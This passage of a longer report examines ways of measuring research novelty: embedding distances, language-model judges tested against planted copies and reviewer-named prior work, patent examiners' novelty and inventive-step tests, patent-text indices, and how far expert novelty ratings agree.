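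The group tested the method on two sets of papers, from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and the journal *Nature Medicine*. Each result below is the chance that a randomly chosen novel paper scores higher than a randomly chosen non-novel one, so guessing would give 0.5. The mixed set combines novel medical papers with non-novel machine-learning papers.

| Method | NeurIPS | *Nature Medicine* | Mixed |
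|---|---|---|---|
| Relative neighbour density | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Average distance from the five nearest papers | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.36 |

The fall to 0.36 shows how misleading plain distances can be across fields. But the test is a weak check on whether either method measures novelty. The "novel" papers all appeared in 2024 or 2025, and the "non-novel" ones were the most cited papers of earlier years. One of these was *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the architecture behind today's language models. It was highly novel then, but now lies in a dense cluster because so many people followed it. A program that used only the publication date would have scored a perfect 1. Wang, Cui and colleagues concede that their non-novel examples may be too easy to tell apart from the novel ones.

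A relative score also can't show that a whole field has become more exploratory. If all the field's papers spread out equally, an idea's average distance and its neighbours' averages would rise together, and the score would stay the same.

### Language models that read earlier papers

An embedding reduces a paper to one point, and a short distance between two points doesn't show what the papers have in common. A language model can read the earlier work and give reasons for its judgment, but someone has to find the right papers first.

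Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, put most of their effort into that search. Their system has a model write search queries, and also uses the whole idea to look for similar passages in other papers. It keeps the 100 papers with the most similar embeddings, which a model then ranks by whether they share the idea's purpose, mechanism, method of evaluation and area of application. A model then judges whether the idea is novel, using the ten best matches and 15 examples labelled by experts. The standard is generous, since an idea passes if it differs from every retrieved paper in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation. It also passes if it combines known elements in a new way or applies them in a new area.

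They then tested the system on 58 ideas that were not novel, both with its full search and with parts of the search removed. The full system caught 52. It caught 8 when it ranked papers by general relevance instead of by specific features, and 3 when it used only keyword search. The drop from 52 to 8 is surprising, because the two rankings shared about eight of their top ten papers on average. If the result holds up, a verdict can depend on whether one or two particular papers reach the judge. The test included no novel ideas, so it doesn't show how often the system wrongly labels a novel idea as not novel.

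The wording of the prompt also mattered. On a validation set of ten ideas, accuracy was 0% with one prompt and 60% with another that asked for much the same comparison. Shahid and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### Comparing one claim at a time

A single judgment of a whole paper's novelty doesn't show which parts are new. Liu and colleagues built ClaimNov, which breaks a proposal into one to four claims and labels each as a problem, method, resource or result. For each claim, it retrieves the most similar claims of the same type, at least ten if the pool has that many and no more than one per paper. A language model then rates how fully each retrieved claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully covered).

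The system converts each rating to a number between 0 and 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. It sorts these numbers from highest to lowest, so that *e*₁ is the strongest match, and gives each one half the weight of the one before:

coverage = (*e*₁ + ½*e*₂ + ¼*e*₃ + …) / (1 + ½ + ¼ + …)

The claim's novelty is one minus its coverage. The proposal's novelty is the weighted average of its claims' novelty scores, with weights of 0.4 for problems, 0.3 for results, 0.2 for methods and 0.1 for resources.

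Here is a proposal with two claims, with only three matches each to keep the sums short.

| Claim | Ratings | Converted | Coverage | Novelty | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 5, 3, 1 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.25 / 1.75 = 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.2 |
| Problem | 2, 2, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0.375 / 1.75 = 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.4 |

The proposal scores (0.2 × 0.29 + 0.4 × 0.79) / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.62, so an old method applied to a fairly new problem counts as moderately novel.

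The weights reflect a view of what matters in AI research, and they strongly affect the score. If methods had a weight of 0.4 and problems 0.2, the same proposal would score 0.45. Liu and colleagues say that users in other fields can adjust the weights, but a forecaster comparing mathematics with biology would then be using two different scales.

The formula also gives too little weight to a single perfect match. If one earlier paper fully covers a claim, the claim is not new. But if the other nine retrieved papers are unrelated, the claim still gets a novelty of 0.50, because the first match has only about half of the total weight. ClaimNov does not rely on this score for its verdict, however. A stronger model reads the claims, matches and ratings, then passes or fails the proposal. This version did well in an audit with disguised papers, which a later section covers.

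A check that looks up each claim separately may find nothing new in a paper that is novel because it combines known claims in a way nobody had thought of.

### Testing measures by changing the pool

Testing any of these measures is difficult because nobody has a list of papers with their true novelty. Liu and Zhai avoid the problem by keeping the paper fixed and changing the reference pool. They don't need to know how novel the paper is, only which way its score should move. Their benchmark has three axioms:

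- **Redundancy.** The score should fall when the pool covers more of the paper's content.
- **Relevance.** The score should rise when the pool becomes less relevant to the paper.
- **Time.** The score should fall when the pool moves to a later period, because later work has had more time to reach or absorb the same ideas.

They chose ten AI research tasks, including code generation, drug discovery and the analysis of brain signals, and sampled 100 papers from each. Each paper's pool contained earlier papers on the same task. To test partial redundancy, they had a language model split the paper's abstract into about seven claims and reword them. They then added some of these claims to the abstracts of papers in the pool, one claim per abstract.

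For five of the systems, the table gives the percentage of papers whose score moved in the right direction. An unchanged score counts as a failure, and random movement would succeed about half the time. NovaScore compares individual claims. The AI Scientist check, which comes from an early system for automated research, has a language model read the retrieved papers. It ran on only three of the ten tasks. RAG-Novelty is a language model that rates papers from 1 to 10.

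| Change to the pool | Correct movement | Nearest paper | Relative density | NovaScore | AI Scientist check | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | Down | 100 | 99 | 73 | 70 | 28 |
| Add a paraphrase | Down | 99 | 97 | 49 | 73 | 26 |
| Scatter 25% of the claims | Down | 66 | 53 | 43 | 50 | 24 |
| Substitute a distant field | Up | 100 | 99 | 46 | 89 | 29 |
| Remove the papers it cites | Up | 59 | 79 | 38 | 64 | 23 |
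| Replace the newest earlier papers with later ones | Down | 42 | 36 | 31 | 40 | 17 |

Nearest-paper distance detects copies and paraphrases almost perfectly, because either one becomes the nearest paper, at a distance close to zero. It does much worse when the claims are scattered across papers in the pool, because none of them closely resembles the paper being tested. When Liu and Zhai instead put all the claims into one paper in the pool, the score fell below its original level in 79% of cases.

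RAG-Novelty's result is the strangest. When the retrieved papers included a verbatim copy of the paper being rated, its rating stayed the same for 53% of papers and rose for another 19%, whereas a person who found the copy would stop calling the paper original. RAG-Novelty's model never reads the retrieved papers. It receives only their average similarity to the new paper and their average date, so one copy makes little difference to its input. The AI Scientist check, whose model does read the text, responded to copies much more often. Both used small models that are now well behind the best, but a stronger model given only the two averages still couldn't spot the copy. A different model produced the same pattern.

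Another system, OpenNovelty, also breaks papers into claims, but it must identify the earlier work that covers them. In a smaller test on two of the tasks, it identified the planted source for every exact copy, for 96–100% of paraphrases and for 76–78% of papers with scattered claims. It made no false identifications in 99 unaltered pools. It uses about half a million tokens (pieces of words) per paper, so running it on a large archive would be expensive.

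A tournament between research ideas failed in a different way. In this method, a model repeatedly guesses which of two proposals a conference accepted, and the winners rise in the ranking. On code generation, adding a copy of a paper lowered the paper's rank in 71% of cases, but adding an unrelated paper lowered it in 73%, so the drop came from having an extra competitor rather than from the repeated content.

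The benchmark counts only the direction in which a score moves, and the movements were small. After Liu and Zhai scattered every claim in a paper's abstract across the pool, the average nearest-paper distance fell from 0.230 to 0.206, so a paper with nothing new in its abstract kept 90% of its score. It kept 92% on NovaScore and 96% on relative density. Someone who looked only at the score could easily take such a paper for an original one. Relative density had a 99% success rate with exact copies, but its score still moved little, because a copy replaces just one of the 50 distances in the paper's average and lowers that average by only a few per cent.

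### Scores against older and newer literature

To test the axiom of time, Liu and Zhai divided each pool by date into four equal groups. For 73% of papers, nearest-paper distance was lower against the second-oldest group than against the oldest, but only 60% had a lower distance against the newest group than against the second-newest. The distance fell at every step from the oldest group to the newest for 24% of papers, the best result of any system.

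No system reliably gave a paper a lower score against literature published after it. This is weaker evidence against the systems than their failures with copied text. The later papers covered a median of only 232 days, and in most cases none of them cited the paper under test, so they may not have taken up its ideas yet. However, the result hardly changed when Liu and Zhai looked only at the 22% of papers that at least one later paper cited. On these, nearest-paper distance moved in the right direction 48% of the time.

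Their explanation is that the scores partly reflect when the pool's papers were written. Vocabulary changes, so a paper tends to be closest to work from its own time. This could mislead a forecaster who compares each year's AI papers with a fixed pool that ends in, say, 2024. As terminology changed, the papers' novelty scores would rise even if their ideas were no more novel than before.

### Prior work that reviewers named

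Planted copies are artificial, so Liu and Zhai also looked for cases of people disputing a paper's novelty. They searched the reviews of about 8,300 ICLR submissions for statements that a particular earlier paper had already done the work or something close to it. They found 197 cases in which the earlier paper was also in their collection. For each, they scored the submission with and without that paper in the pool.

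| Measure | Score fell | No change | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest paper | 50 | 147 | 0 |
| Relative density | 67 | 126 | 4 |
| NovaScore | 47 | 103 | 47 |

NovaScore was as likely to rise as to fall, so its movements look like noise. Nearest-paper distance never rose, but it fell in only a quarter of cases, because it measures only the distance to the closest paper in the pool. Adding a paper lowers the score only if that paper is closer than every other, and the papers that reviewers named had a median rank of eighth. For example, if the closest paper is at a distance of 0.12 and the reviewer's paper is eighth closest, at 0.19, the score is 0.12 with or without the reviewer's paper.

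The embeddings had therefore placed the relevant paper near the top of the list, but the formula did not use it. Liu and Zhai estimate that a score based on the 20 or so nearest papers would have included the reviewer's paper in more than half the cases. But averaging can obscure an exact copy. If the 20 distances are all about 0.2, adding a copy lowers their average only to 0.19, whereas the nearest-paper distance drops to zero. A user who wants to detect both copies and closely related papers would have to calculate both numbers.

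Claim-level matching isn't necessarily better at finding the paper a reviewer has in mind. Liu and colleagues ran a related test on 160 disputed submissions, rewritten as proposals, and compared each with a pool of about 20 papers. The reviewer's paper was the closest match by embedding in 37% of cases, but ClaimNov's top-rated match in only 21%. Liu and colleagues suggest that reviewers tend to name a paper that resembles the submission as a whole. ClaimNov also sometimes fails to extract the disputed claim.

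### What small, fixed pools leave out

The tests support using nearest-paper distance as a quick first check for copies and paraphrases, followed by a claim-by-claim comparison that cites its sources. They give much less support for treating the score as a measure of how novel a text is, or for averaging it over a year's output and inferring progress from the trend.

They also leave out the hardest part, which is finding the relevant work among tens of millions of papers. The pools in Liu and Zhai's benchmark contain one to two thousand papers, all on the right task, and those of Liu and colleagues contain between 20 and 400. A system that fails to react to a paper it has been given will do no better when it must first find that paper, but success in a small pool is only weak evidence of success in a large one.

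A larger pool could reduce, but not increase, the number of the 197 cases in which the nearest-paper distance changed. Every paper that was closer than the one the reviewer named would still be in the pool, and some of the additional papers might also be closer.

Fixed pools also can't control what a language model learned in training. A model used as a judge may draw on a paper from its training data even after the testers have removed that paper from the pool, so the tests show only how the pool changes a verdict that may depend partly on training data. All the papers in the benchmark are in English and about AI.

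The paraphrases were also easier to match than much real prior work. Liu and Zhai told the model to change the wording and sentence structure but let it keep technical terms, and the paraphrased abstracts stayed very close to the originals in embedding space. A measure could pass all of these tests and still score a solution to Erdős problem 515 as new, because the paper that had already settled the problem used different vocabulary.

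## Prior-art search in patent examination

Patent offices judged novelty long before anyone could compute the distance between two texts. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, so the office first has to check that the public doesn't already have it. An examiner who rejects an invention as old must name the earlier disclosure that contains it, whereas most novelty scores can be computed without naming one.

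### The test for novelty

A patent application includes a list of claims, each a single sentence defining something the applicant wants to own. The examiner splits a claim into its elements, such as parts, steps or properties, and searches for them in what was public before the application's date. The claim lacks novelty, or is "anticipated", if one earlier document discloses all its elements in the same combination. The examiner may not combine elements from several documents to show this.

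A document can disclose an element without naming it. The European Patent Office (EPO) guidelines, under *Implicit features or well-known equivalents*, require only that a skilled reader could derive the element "directly and unambiguously". For example, a text about a use of rubber that clearly depends on its elasticity also discloses the use of an elastic material. But the examiner can't treat the text as disclosing well-known substitutes that it leaves out.

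In an invented example, an applicant claims a plant pot with a water tank, a moisture sensor, a valve that releases water from the tank when the soil is dry, and a light sensor that keeps the valve shut during the day. The examiner finds two documents.

| Element of the claim | 2015 patent on a self-watering pot | 2018 article on greenhouse sprinklers |
|---|---|---|
| Water tank | Yes | No, the water comes from the mains |
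| Moisture sensor | Yes | Yes |
| Valve releasing water from the tank when the soil is dry | Yes | No, the valve is on the mains pipe |
| Light sensor that keeps the valve shut by day | No | Yes |

The two documents together disclose all four elements, but neither does so alone, so the claim is new. It would not be new if a single document, even an obscure newsletter, had described the whole pot. ClaimNov's scoring formula does not include this single-document rule.

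Legal novelty is easy to establish, because adding one element to a claim is enough. If the applicant specified that the pot is striped, the claim would be new compared with any document that shows only plain pots.

Patent law also differs from mathematics in that a claim to a narrow range of values may be new even if an earlier document disclosed a broader range containing it. In mathematics, a proof for the broader range also covers every narrower range within it, which is why GPT-5 Pro's gradient-descent proof was not new. Anyone applying the patent test to AI proofs would have to change its rule on ranges.

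The legal standard can also change. The EPO used to accept a narrower range as new only if it was small compared with the known range and far enough from the earlier document's examples. According to the law firm Marks & Clerk's *2026 EPO Guidelines*, the office has dropped these criteria and applies its general novelty test, so it could decide the same claim differently in 2026 than in 2025.

### The test for inventive step

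A new claim must also involve an inventive step, which US law calls non-obviousness. Here the examiner may combine documents, but only if a skilled person would have had a reason to do so. This skilled person is a legal fiction, a competent practitioner who knows all the relevant prior art. EPO examiners usually follow the "problem-and-solution approach", whose stages appear in the EPO's *D. Inventive step*. For the plant pot, they would go like this:

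1. Choose the closest prior art, the most promising starting point for reaching the invention. This is the 2015 patent.
2. Identify what the claim adds and what technical effect that has. The light sensor stops the pot from watering by day, when more water evaporates, so the pot wastes less.
3. Define the technical problem without hinting at the solution. The problem is how to lose less water to evaporation. "How to avoid watering by day" would give away the answer.
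4. Decide whether the skilled person, starting from the 2015 patent and facing this problem, would have arrived at the claimed pot.

A claim is obvious only if the skilled person had a reason to arrive at it, not just the ability. If the 2018 article explains that the sprinklers wait until dark to save water, it gives the skilled person a reason to add a light sensor to the pot, and the claim is obvious. If the sprinklers wait until dark only to keep visitors dry, the skilled person could have borrowed the sensor but had no evident reason to, so the claim may count as inventive. Adding stripes to the pot wouldn't make the claim any less obvious, because they have no technical effect.

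European search reports record the outcome with letters. An X marks a document that defeats a claim's novelty or inventive step on its own. A Y marks one that defeats the inventive step in combination with another document, and an A marks background that defeats neither. In the first version of the pot example, both documents would get a Y. The same document can get different letters for different claims. In an example in the guidelines, under *Relationship between documents and claims*, a 1990 patent application is marked X against claim 1, Y against claims 2 to 5 and A against claims 6 to 10. A forecaster can't count every X as a case of missing novelty, because some claims marked X are new but obvious.

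Inventive step is more relevant to forecasting than novelty. An AI system that only recombined published work in predictable ways could often pass the novelty test, but it should fail the inventive-step test. However, the inventive-step standard depends on what the skilled person can do. *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*, an article in epi Information, the journal of the European patent attorneys' institute, discusses whether examiners should assume that the skilled person consults language models. If examiners assumed this, better models would make more inventions obvious, and the share of AI-assisted claims that pass could fall even as the AI systems improved.

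### Scores built from patent text

Economists who want to compare inventions across decades need a score rather than a yes-or-no verdict. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, built one from the text of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010. They first give each word in a patent a weight:

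weight = (word's share of the patent's text) × log[earlier patents / (1 + earlier patents containing the word)]

A word counts for more if the patent uses it often and few earlier patents contain it. When comparing two patents, the method uses the counts from the date of the earlier one. Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent, for example, was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". So many later patents used the phrase that a count over the whole period would have given it little weight.

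The similarity of two patents is the cosine similarity of their word weights, which runs from 0 to 1. A patent's importance is then

importance = (sum of similarities to later patents) / (sum of similarities to earlier patents)

The earlier patents are those from the previous five years, and the later ones are those from the next one, five or ten years. If a patent's similarities add up to 200 with earlier patents and 800 with later ones, its importance is 800/200, or 4. A routine patent in a crowded field might have sums of 1,000 and 2,000, so its importance would be only 2 even though it resembles later work more. The ratio mixes novelty with significance, because only the denominator measures novelty, while the numerator reflects influence, or at least popularity.

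Kelly and colleagues checked the ratio against about 250 historically significant patents. On average, the ratio ranked these above 74% of all patents, while citations ranked them above 54%. Adjusting for differences between years narrowed the gap to 78% against 75%. The ratio put Morse code and pasteurization in the bottom fifth. Among similar patents, moving from the median to the 90th percentile of importance predicted 20–25% more citations in later years, relative to the median. The link with market value was much weaker, as the same move raised a patent's estimated value by less than half a per cent.

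They also built a yearly index, the number of patents in the top tenth for importance divided by the US population. When the index was one standard deviation higher, annual productivity growth over the next ten years was 0.5% to 2% higher. Nobody could have used the index to forecast that growth, because calculating it for a given year requires patents from the following ten years. They also subtracted each year's average score to remove the effects of changing language. If AI made every patent in a year more novel by the same amount, this step would remove that increase from the scores.

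Arts, Hou and Gomez (2021), in *Natural language processing to identify the creation and impact of new technologies*, counted the words, phrases and word pairs that each US patent was the first to use. Of 5.6 million patents filed since 1980, 10% introduced a new word and 80% a new word pair. A second set of scores weights each new term by how many later patents reuse it.

Their first test compared 259 patents behind Nobel Prizes and other awards with 259 patents from about the same time that used similar words. A statistical model using new word pairs, plus background facts such as patent length and field, identified 73% of the award patents. When they replaced the word pairs with a ratio much like Kelly and colleagues', the model identified 61%, and the ratio had no detectable effect. The two research teams reached different conclusions about similar measures, probably in part because separating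 an award patent from a close textual match is harder than ranking it among all patents.

The second test is more relevant to novelty because it uses examiners' decisions. Arts and colleagues took 651,478 patents that the US, European and Japanese offices had all granted. They matched these with the same number of patents that the US office had granted but that the other two had rejected or applicants had withdrawn from those offices. The model with new word pairs identified 60% of the patents granted by all three, compared with 50% expected by chance. The groups were hard to tell apart because examiners also reject applications for reasons other than lack of novelty, and applicants rarely file weak inventions in three places. Still, the result suggests that a forecaster could not use word counts to predict examiners' decisions on individual inventions.

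Word counts also depend on when a technology gets its name. The first Bluetooth patent doesn't contain the word "Bluetooth" because its backers chose the name later, though it does contain other new terms that count towards its score. Applicants may also invent jargon to make their claims look newer.

The method used to compare texts can reverse the measured trend. Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space*, measured how similar US patents were to others issued in the same year, from 1836 to 2023. Similarity rose by about 1.5 standard deviations under a standard word-weighting method, related to the one Kelly and colleagues used, but fell by about the same amount when measured with embeddings from a neural network.

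To decide between embeddings and word weights, Ganguli and colleagues used 215 "interferences", cases in which the US patent office found that independent applicants were claiming the same invention. They tested how well each method picked out 322 matching pairs from 96,580. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the embeddings scored 0.64 and the word weights 0.45. Word weights fail, for example, to connect a nineteenth-century "velocipede" with a modern "bicycle". Both methods did much better than chance, so someone who had tested only the word weights might have trusted the wrong trend. The study measures similarity between inventions of the same year, not novelty relative to prior art, but a forecaster who uses patent text to measure novelty faces the same risk.

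### Can language models do the examiner's job?

Some tests give a language model the relevant earlier document and ask only whether the claim is novel. *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?* (2025) reports that Llama 3 70B, an older open model, beat a human benchmark under some prompts. The model tended to answer "novel", but it was usually right when it called a claim not novel.

Knappich, Hätty and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Novel and Why?*, built a harder test from European patent examination records in computing and communications. It contains 3,658 claims, half of them novel, each paired with the closest earlier patent. The non-novel claims are first versions that an examiner rejected, and the novel ones are versions that the patent office later granted. For each claim, a model has to find the passages in the earlier patent that disclose the claim's elements, identify any new elements,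 and judge whether the whole claim is novel.

The best language model reached 70.7% accuracy, with a catch rate of about 67% and a false-alarm rate of about 26%, both calculated from the published figures. But a small classifier that was given only the claim, not the earlier patent, reached 75.2%, so it can't have been judging novelty. Applicants usually amend a rejected claim by adding limitations, so words such as "wherein" and extra punctuation help to identify the claims the office granted. Knappich and colleagues had already removed the strongest clues, such as differences in length.

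The best language model correctly judged 67.5% of the 278 claims that the classifier had got wrong, which suggests that it did compare the claims with the earlier patent. Anyone testing a novelty measure should run a similar check, because high accuracy may come from the style of the text.

Working through a claim element by element, as an examiner does, raised the largest model's score for identifying new elements from 44.7 to 59.7 out of 100 but reduced the accuracy of its overall verdicts from 69.1% to 63.3%. Giving a smaller model the passages that the examiner had cited made almost no difference to its accuracy, so finding the right passage was not its main difficulty. The share of claims judged novel ranged from 3% to 88% depending on the model and procedure, although the true share was about half. The study used only open-weight models, partly because patent work is confidential, and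 stronger systems may do better.

These tests leave out the search for prior art. *Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) includes it. AI agents receive 1,000 US applications as first filed and can search 1,011,901 patents and 52,105 scientific papers. For each application, the tools return only documents from before its filing date. An agent sees titles and abstracts, selects documents to open, and writes an examiner's report. The test records the share of the real examiner's cited documents that the agent's searches returned, the share it opened, and the share it used in its report. This separates failing to find a document from failing to recognise its importance.

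Wang and colleagues found that even strong frontier models struggle to find prior art, and that the accuracy of the final decision does not fully measure the quality of the examination. An agent may correctly reject a claim without finding the document that justifies the rejection. In *PatRe*, another 2026 benchmark, models imitated the language of patent examination well but also struggled to analyze prior art precisely. Real searches are harder than those in Wang and colleagues' test, because they made sure that their collection contained every document the examiners had cited, and it is less than a tenth the size of the US patent record alone.

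Patent offices are adopting AI. According to *EPO Guidelines 2026*, by the software company Solve Intelligence, the EPO's 2026 guidelines formalise the use of AI in its procedures. This shows that the office accepts the tools, but it doesn't show how often they miss a relevant document.

### What patents reveal about AI research

Patents have serious drawbacks as forecasting data, the first of which is delay. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after its first filing date, so an invention filed in December 2026 would become public in mid-2028. Scoring its importance over a ten-year window would require patents filed up to the end of 2036, many of which would not be public until 2038 or later.

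Patents also don't show how much of the work AI did. Most patent systems require a human inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this rule by naming his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor on applications in several countries. A US appeals court ruled against him in 2022, as did the UK Supreme Court in 2023. A patent on an invention that came almost entirely from an AI system therefore names people, just like one on an invention made without AI. Applicants have a reason to emphasise the human contribution, because the patent may depend on it. A rise in the novelty of patents could come from more autonomous AI, better tools for human inventors or neither, and the inventors' names would not show which.

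Much AI research never reaches a patent office. European law excludes mathematical methods and scientific theories as such from patenting, so a proof of an Erdős problem would not appear in the patent record. Companies can also keep a training method secret, or publish it without seeking a patent. Examiners' searches also may not transfer well to research papers. In Wang and colleagues' 1,000 cases, examiners cited 2,946 patents but only 178 papers.

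The number of patents is a poor guide to the number of inventions. Ganguli and colleagues report that US patents grew by 3.9% a year from 1976 to 2023, while the number of distinct inventing entities grew by 2.0%. They suggest that part of the difference may come from companies splitting one invention across several patents or building defensive portfolios. If AI makes applications cheaper to write, applicants could file more of them without inventing more.

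The legal method is more useful to forecasters than the patent data. Someone tracking AI-written papers could split each main result into elements and count the result as already known only if they can cite a passage for every element from a single document. They could separately record results that an expert would have reached by combining known work. Outsiders could then check the cited passages and challenge mistaken verdicts, which they can't do with a similarity score alone.

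A verdict of "new" would still mean only that the search had found no prior art. For example, in April 2002 the US patent office granted five-year-old Steven Olson a patent on a "Method of swinging on a swing".

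## How far experts agree on what is novel

Experts who rate a paper's novelty work largely from memory and, unlike patent examiners, usually don't have to name an earlier document to support their verdict. Two careful experts can therefore disagree because only one of them has read the paper's predecessor. They may also disagree about what counts as novel, if one looks for new methods and the other for new findings.

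People who build automatic novelty measures often test them against expert ratings like these. If experts disagree at random, even a perfect measure will match them only part of the time. A measure can also match experts well by reproducing a bias they share.

### The Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge

Most earlier comparisons with experts were narrow. Shibayama (2026) points out that Faculty Opinions, a common source of expert assessments, covers only biomedicine. In September 2025 the UK Metascience Unit, part of the national research funder UKRI, launched the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge, a competition to test novelty measures across all fields. The organisers argued on the competition's website that the existing measures needed to be validated at scale before anyone could trust them.

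The Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex designed the study with RAND Europe. Demes (2026) reports in *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?* that the Sussex team drew a random sample of recent publications from OpenAlex, a free database of research, and gave experts in the relevant field the full text to rate. Anajama (2026) reports in *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project explores how AI can spot…* that over 41,000 experts rated 37,480 papers for novelty, uniqueness and innovativeness. Experts could give credit for a new theory, method, dataset or discovery, or for a new combination of existing ideas, because the organisers had not defined novelty in advance.

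Thirty teams then tried to predict the ratings, using any method they liked. Each team received a list of papers and returned a novelty score for every one. The rules, set out in the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge's *Take part*, awarded the £300,000 prize to the team whose scores best replicated the experts' ratings. The organisers compared the scores with the ratings using several statistical tests. The timetable published before the launch scheduled teams to test and refine their tools against the experts in January 2026, but Demes writes that entrants never saw the ratings and that the evaluators did not know whose scores they were judging.

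The scoring rule rewarded teams for predicting experts' opinions, not for finding prior art. If an expert praised a paper without knowing that someone had published the same result in 1994, a tool that found the 1994 paper and gave the newer one a low score would have lost marks.

Sources disagree about how many papers the challenge used. Sussex gives 37,480, and RAND Europe's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge* gives "close to 38k", evidently for the same set. But the winning team's announcement, *AI identifies scientific novelty* (2026), gives 100,000 and says experts assessed them all. Perhaps the teams had to score 100,000 papers and the organisers obtained ratings for only 37,480, but this is a guess. The lower figure is safer to use because it comes from the people who collected the ratings.

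### The winning system

In June 2026, the prize went to a team at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, for a system called LLM-Evaluated Novelty and Significance (LENS). A language model reads the paper and a selection of the works it cites, and uses them to reconstruct what the field knew at the time and which questions were open. It then assesses whether the paper offers a new method, a surprising result or a solution to an unsolved problem, and weighs arguments for and against the paper's novelty. It outputs a score from 0 to 100, an interval showing its confidence, and a written justification.

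LENS relies on the paper's authors for much of its reference pool. If they leave out the work that anticipated theirs, LENS may reconstruct a field in which the problem is still open, unless the model has retained the missing work from training.

The system also measures more than novelty, as its name indicates. Samuel Kieling, one of its developers, says in the Jülich announcement: "For us, novelty does not simply mean dissimilarity." The team cares about a work's contribution to scientific progress, which includes its significance. By that definition, a trivial result could get a low score even if nothing like it existed in the prior art. LENS may have matched the experts partly because they also considered importance when rating novelty, but it could equally have won because it analyzed the papers closely.

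It's hard to tell from the announcements how good LENS is. The Jülich team reports the best results on all the criteria, and Demes on most of them. Anajama writes that LENS came closest to the experts but gives no correlation between LENS and the experts, or among the experts. A sample of 37,480 papers is large enough to distinguish two tools that differ only slightly, so the organisers could have reliably identified the best of thirty entries even if all of them were poor.

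The validation also covered only journal articles, so it left out preprints and conference papers, which make up much of machine learning research. Demes works for OpenAlex, which is considering whether to publish a novelty score for the works in its database. That would give forecasters a free public series. Computing the score with an open-weight model, which anyone can store and rerun later, would help keep the scores comparable over time. The Jülich team is testing whether open-weight models perform as well as commercial ones.

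### How often reviewers agree

Peer review provides a rough figure for agreement between experts. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences from 2017 to 2025 and compared pairs of submissions to the same conference. If paper A got a 6 from its second reviewer and paper B got a 4 from its second reviewer, for example, they checked whether reviewers in another position, such as each paper's third reviewer, also scored A above B. Excluding ties, the rankings agreed in 61.0% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

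The 61% figure measures agreement on overall scores, not novelty. It probably also understates how well reviewers could agree, because the second reviewer of paper A is usually not the second reviewer of paper B. If one is strict and the other lenient, their scores can reverse the order of the papers even if both reviewers would have preferred the same one. Bao and colleagues therefore treat 61% as an accuracy that a reliable model should exceed, not as an upper limit.

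A simple model shows where the ceiling might be. Assume that each pair has a right answer, the paper most reviewers would prefer, and that each reviewer independently picks it with probability *p*. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

An agreement of 61% implies that *p* is about 0.73. A perfect measure, one that always picked the right paper, would therefore match a single reviewer only 73% of the time. In the other 27% of cases, the measure would appear to be wrong when the reviewer was. The measure would match the majority vote of five reviewers about 88% of the time.

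The number of ratings per paper therefore matters. If each expert in the Metascience challenge rated only one paper, each paper received about 1.1 ratings on average, and the organisers were mostly comparing the teams' scores with one expert's opinion of each paper. Sarah Otner, who led the project at Sussex, said they wanted good modelling of what "(statistically) noisy, disagreeable humans do".

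Ben Steyn, co-head of the Metascience Unit, draws a stronger conclusion in Anajama's article. He argues that the experts showed significant consensus despite their disagreements, and that a computer can detect it "more reliably than a given human can detect it". This is plausible, but a measure could do so without being very good. In the simple model above, a measure that picks the wrong paper in one pair out of five would match a reviewer 64% of the time, more often than another reviewer would, because it is less erratic than one person.

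Bao and colleagues trained their own model on scientists' ratings of AI-generated ideas. On new pairs of ideas, it picked the one the scientist had rated more novel 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science. Both figures exceed 61%, but the comparison is only rough because each pair came from one scientist rating ideas about their own paper, so differences in strictness between reviewers could not lower the model's score.

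### Novelty ratings that follow quality

Collecting more ratings can't remove a bias that the experts share. If they all tend to rate well-executed papers as more novel, the average rating will have the same bias, and a measure trained on the ratings will learn it.

Liu and Zhai found signs of this in the ICLR reviews from 2022 and 2023, where extreme novelty ratings nearly always matched the decision to accept or reject. They tested whether eight automatic systems could reproduce the ratings of 100 high-rated and 100 low-rated papers for each kind of novelty, technical and empirical. The scores from seven of the systems had correlations between −0.20 and 0.18 with the reviewers' ratings, even though using only the extremes should have made the task easy. The eighth system, RAG-Novelty, had correlations of 0.69 for technical novelty and 0.58 for empirical novelty.

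RAG-Novelty is the system that usually failed to lower a paper's score when its pool contained a verbatim copy. To find out what it was responding to, Liu and Zhai ran several checks:

- Among accepted papers alone, RAG-Novelty's correlation with the reviewers fell to 0.15 or less, statistically indistinguishable from zero.
- When they replaced the summary of each paper's retrieved literature with another paper's, the correlations hardly changed, at 0.68 and 0.58.
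- They asked GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to estimate each paper's chance of acceptance. It ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 87% of the time from the original title and abstract, and 85% of the time from a thorough paraphrase. It could name ICLR as the venue for only about 1% of papers, so it was probably not remembering the decisions.

Liu and Zhai conclude that the system's rating was mainly the model's impression of the title and abstract, which reflected the paper's quality. The check on accepted papers gives this limited support, because 88 of the 89 accepted papers in the technical sample came from the high-novelty group, and even a perfect novelty measure would have had little variation to track. The test with swapped literature is better evidence, although the model saw only two averages calculated from that literature and could still have judged novelty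 from what it remembered of the field. Still, a system that overlooks an exact copy and predicts acceptance well is more likely to be responding to quality than to novelty.

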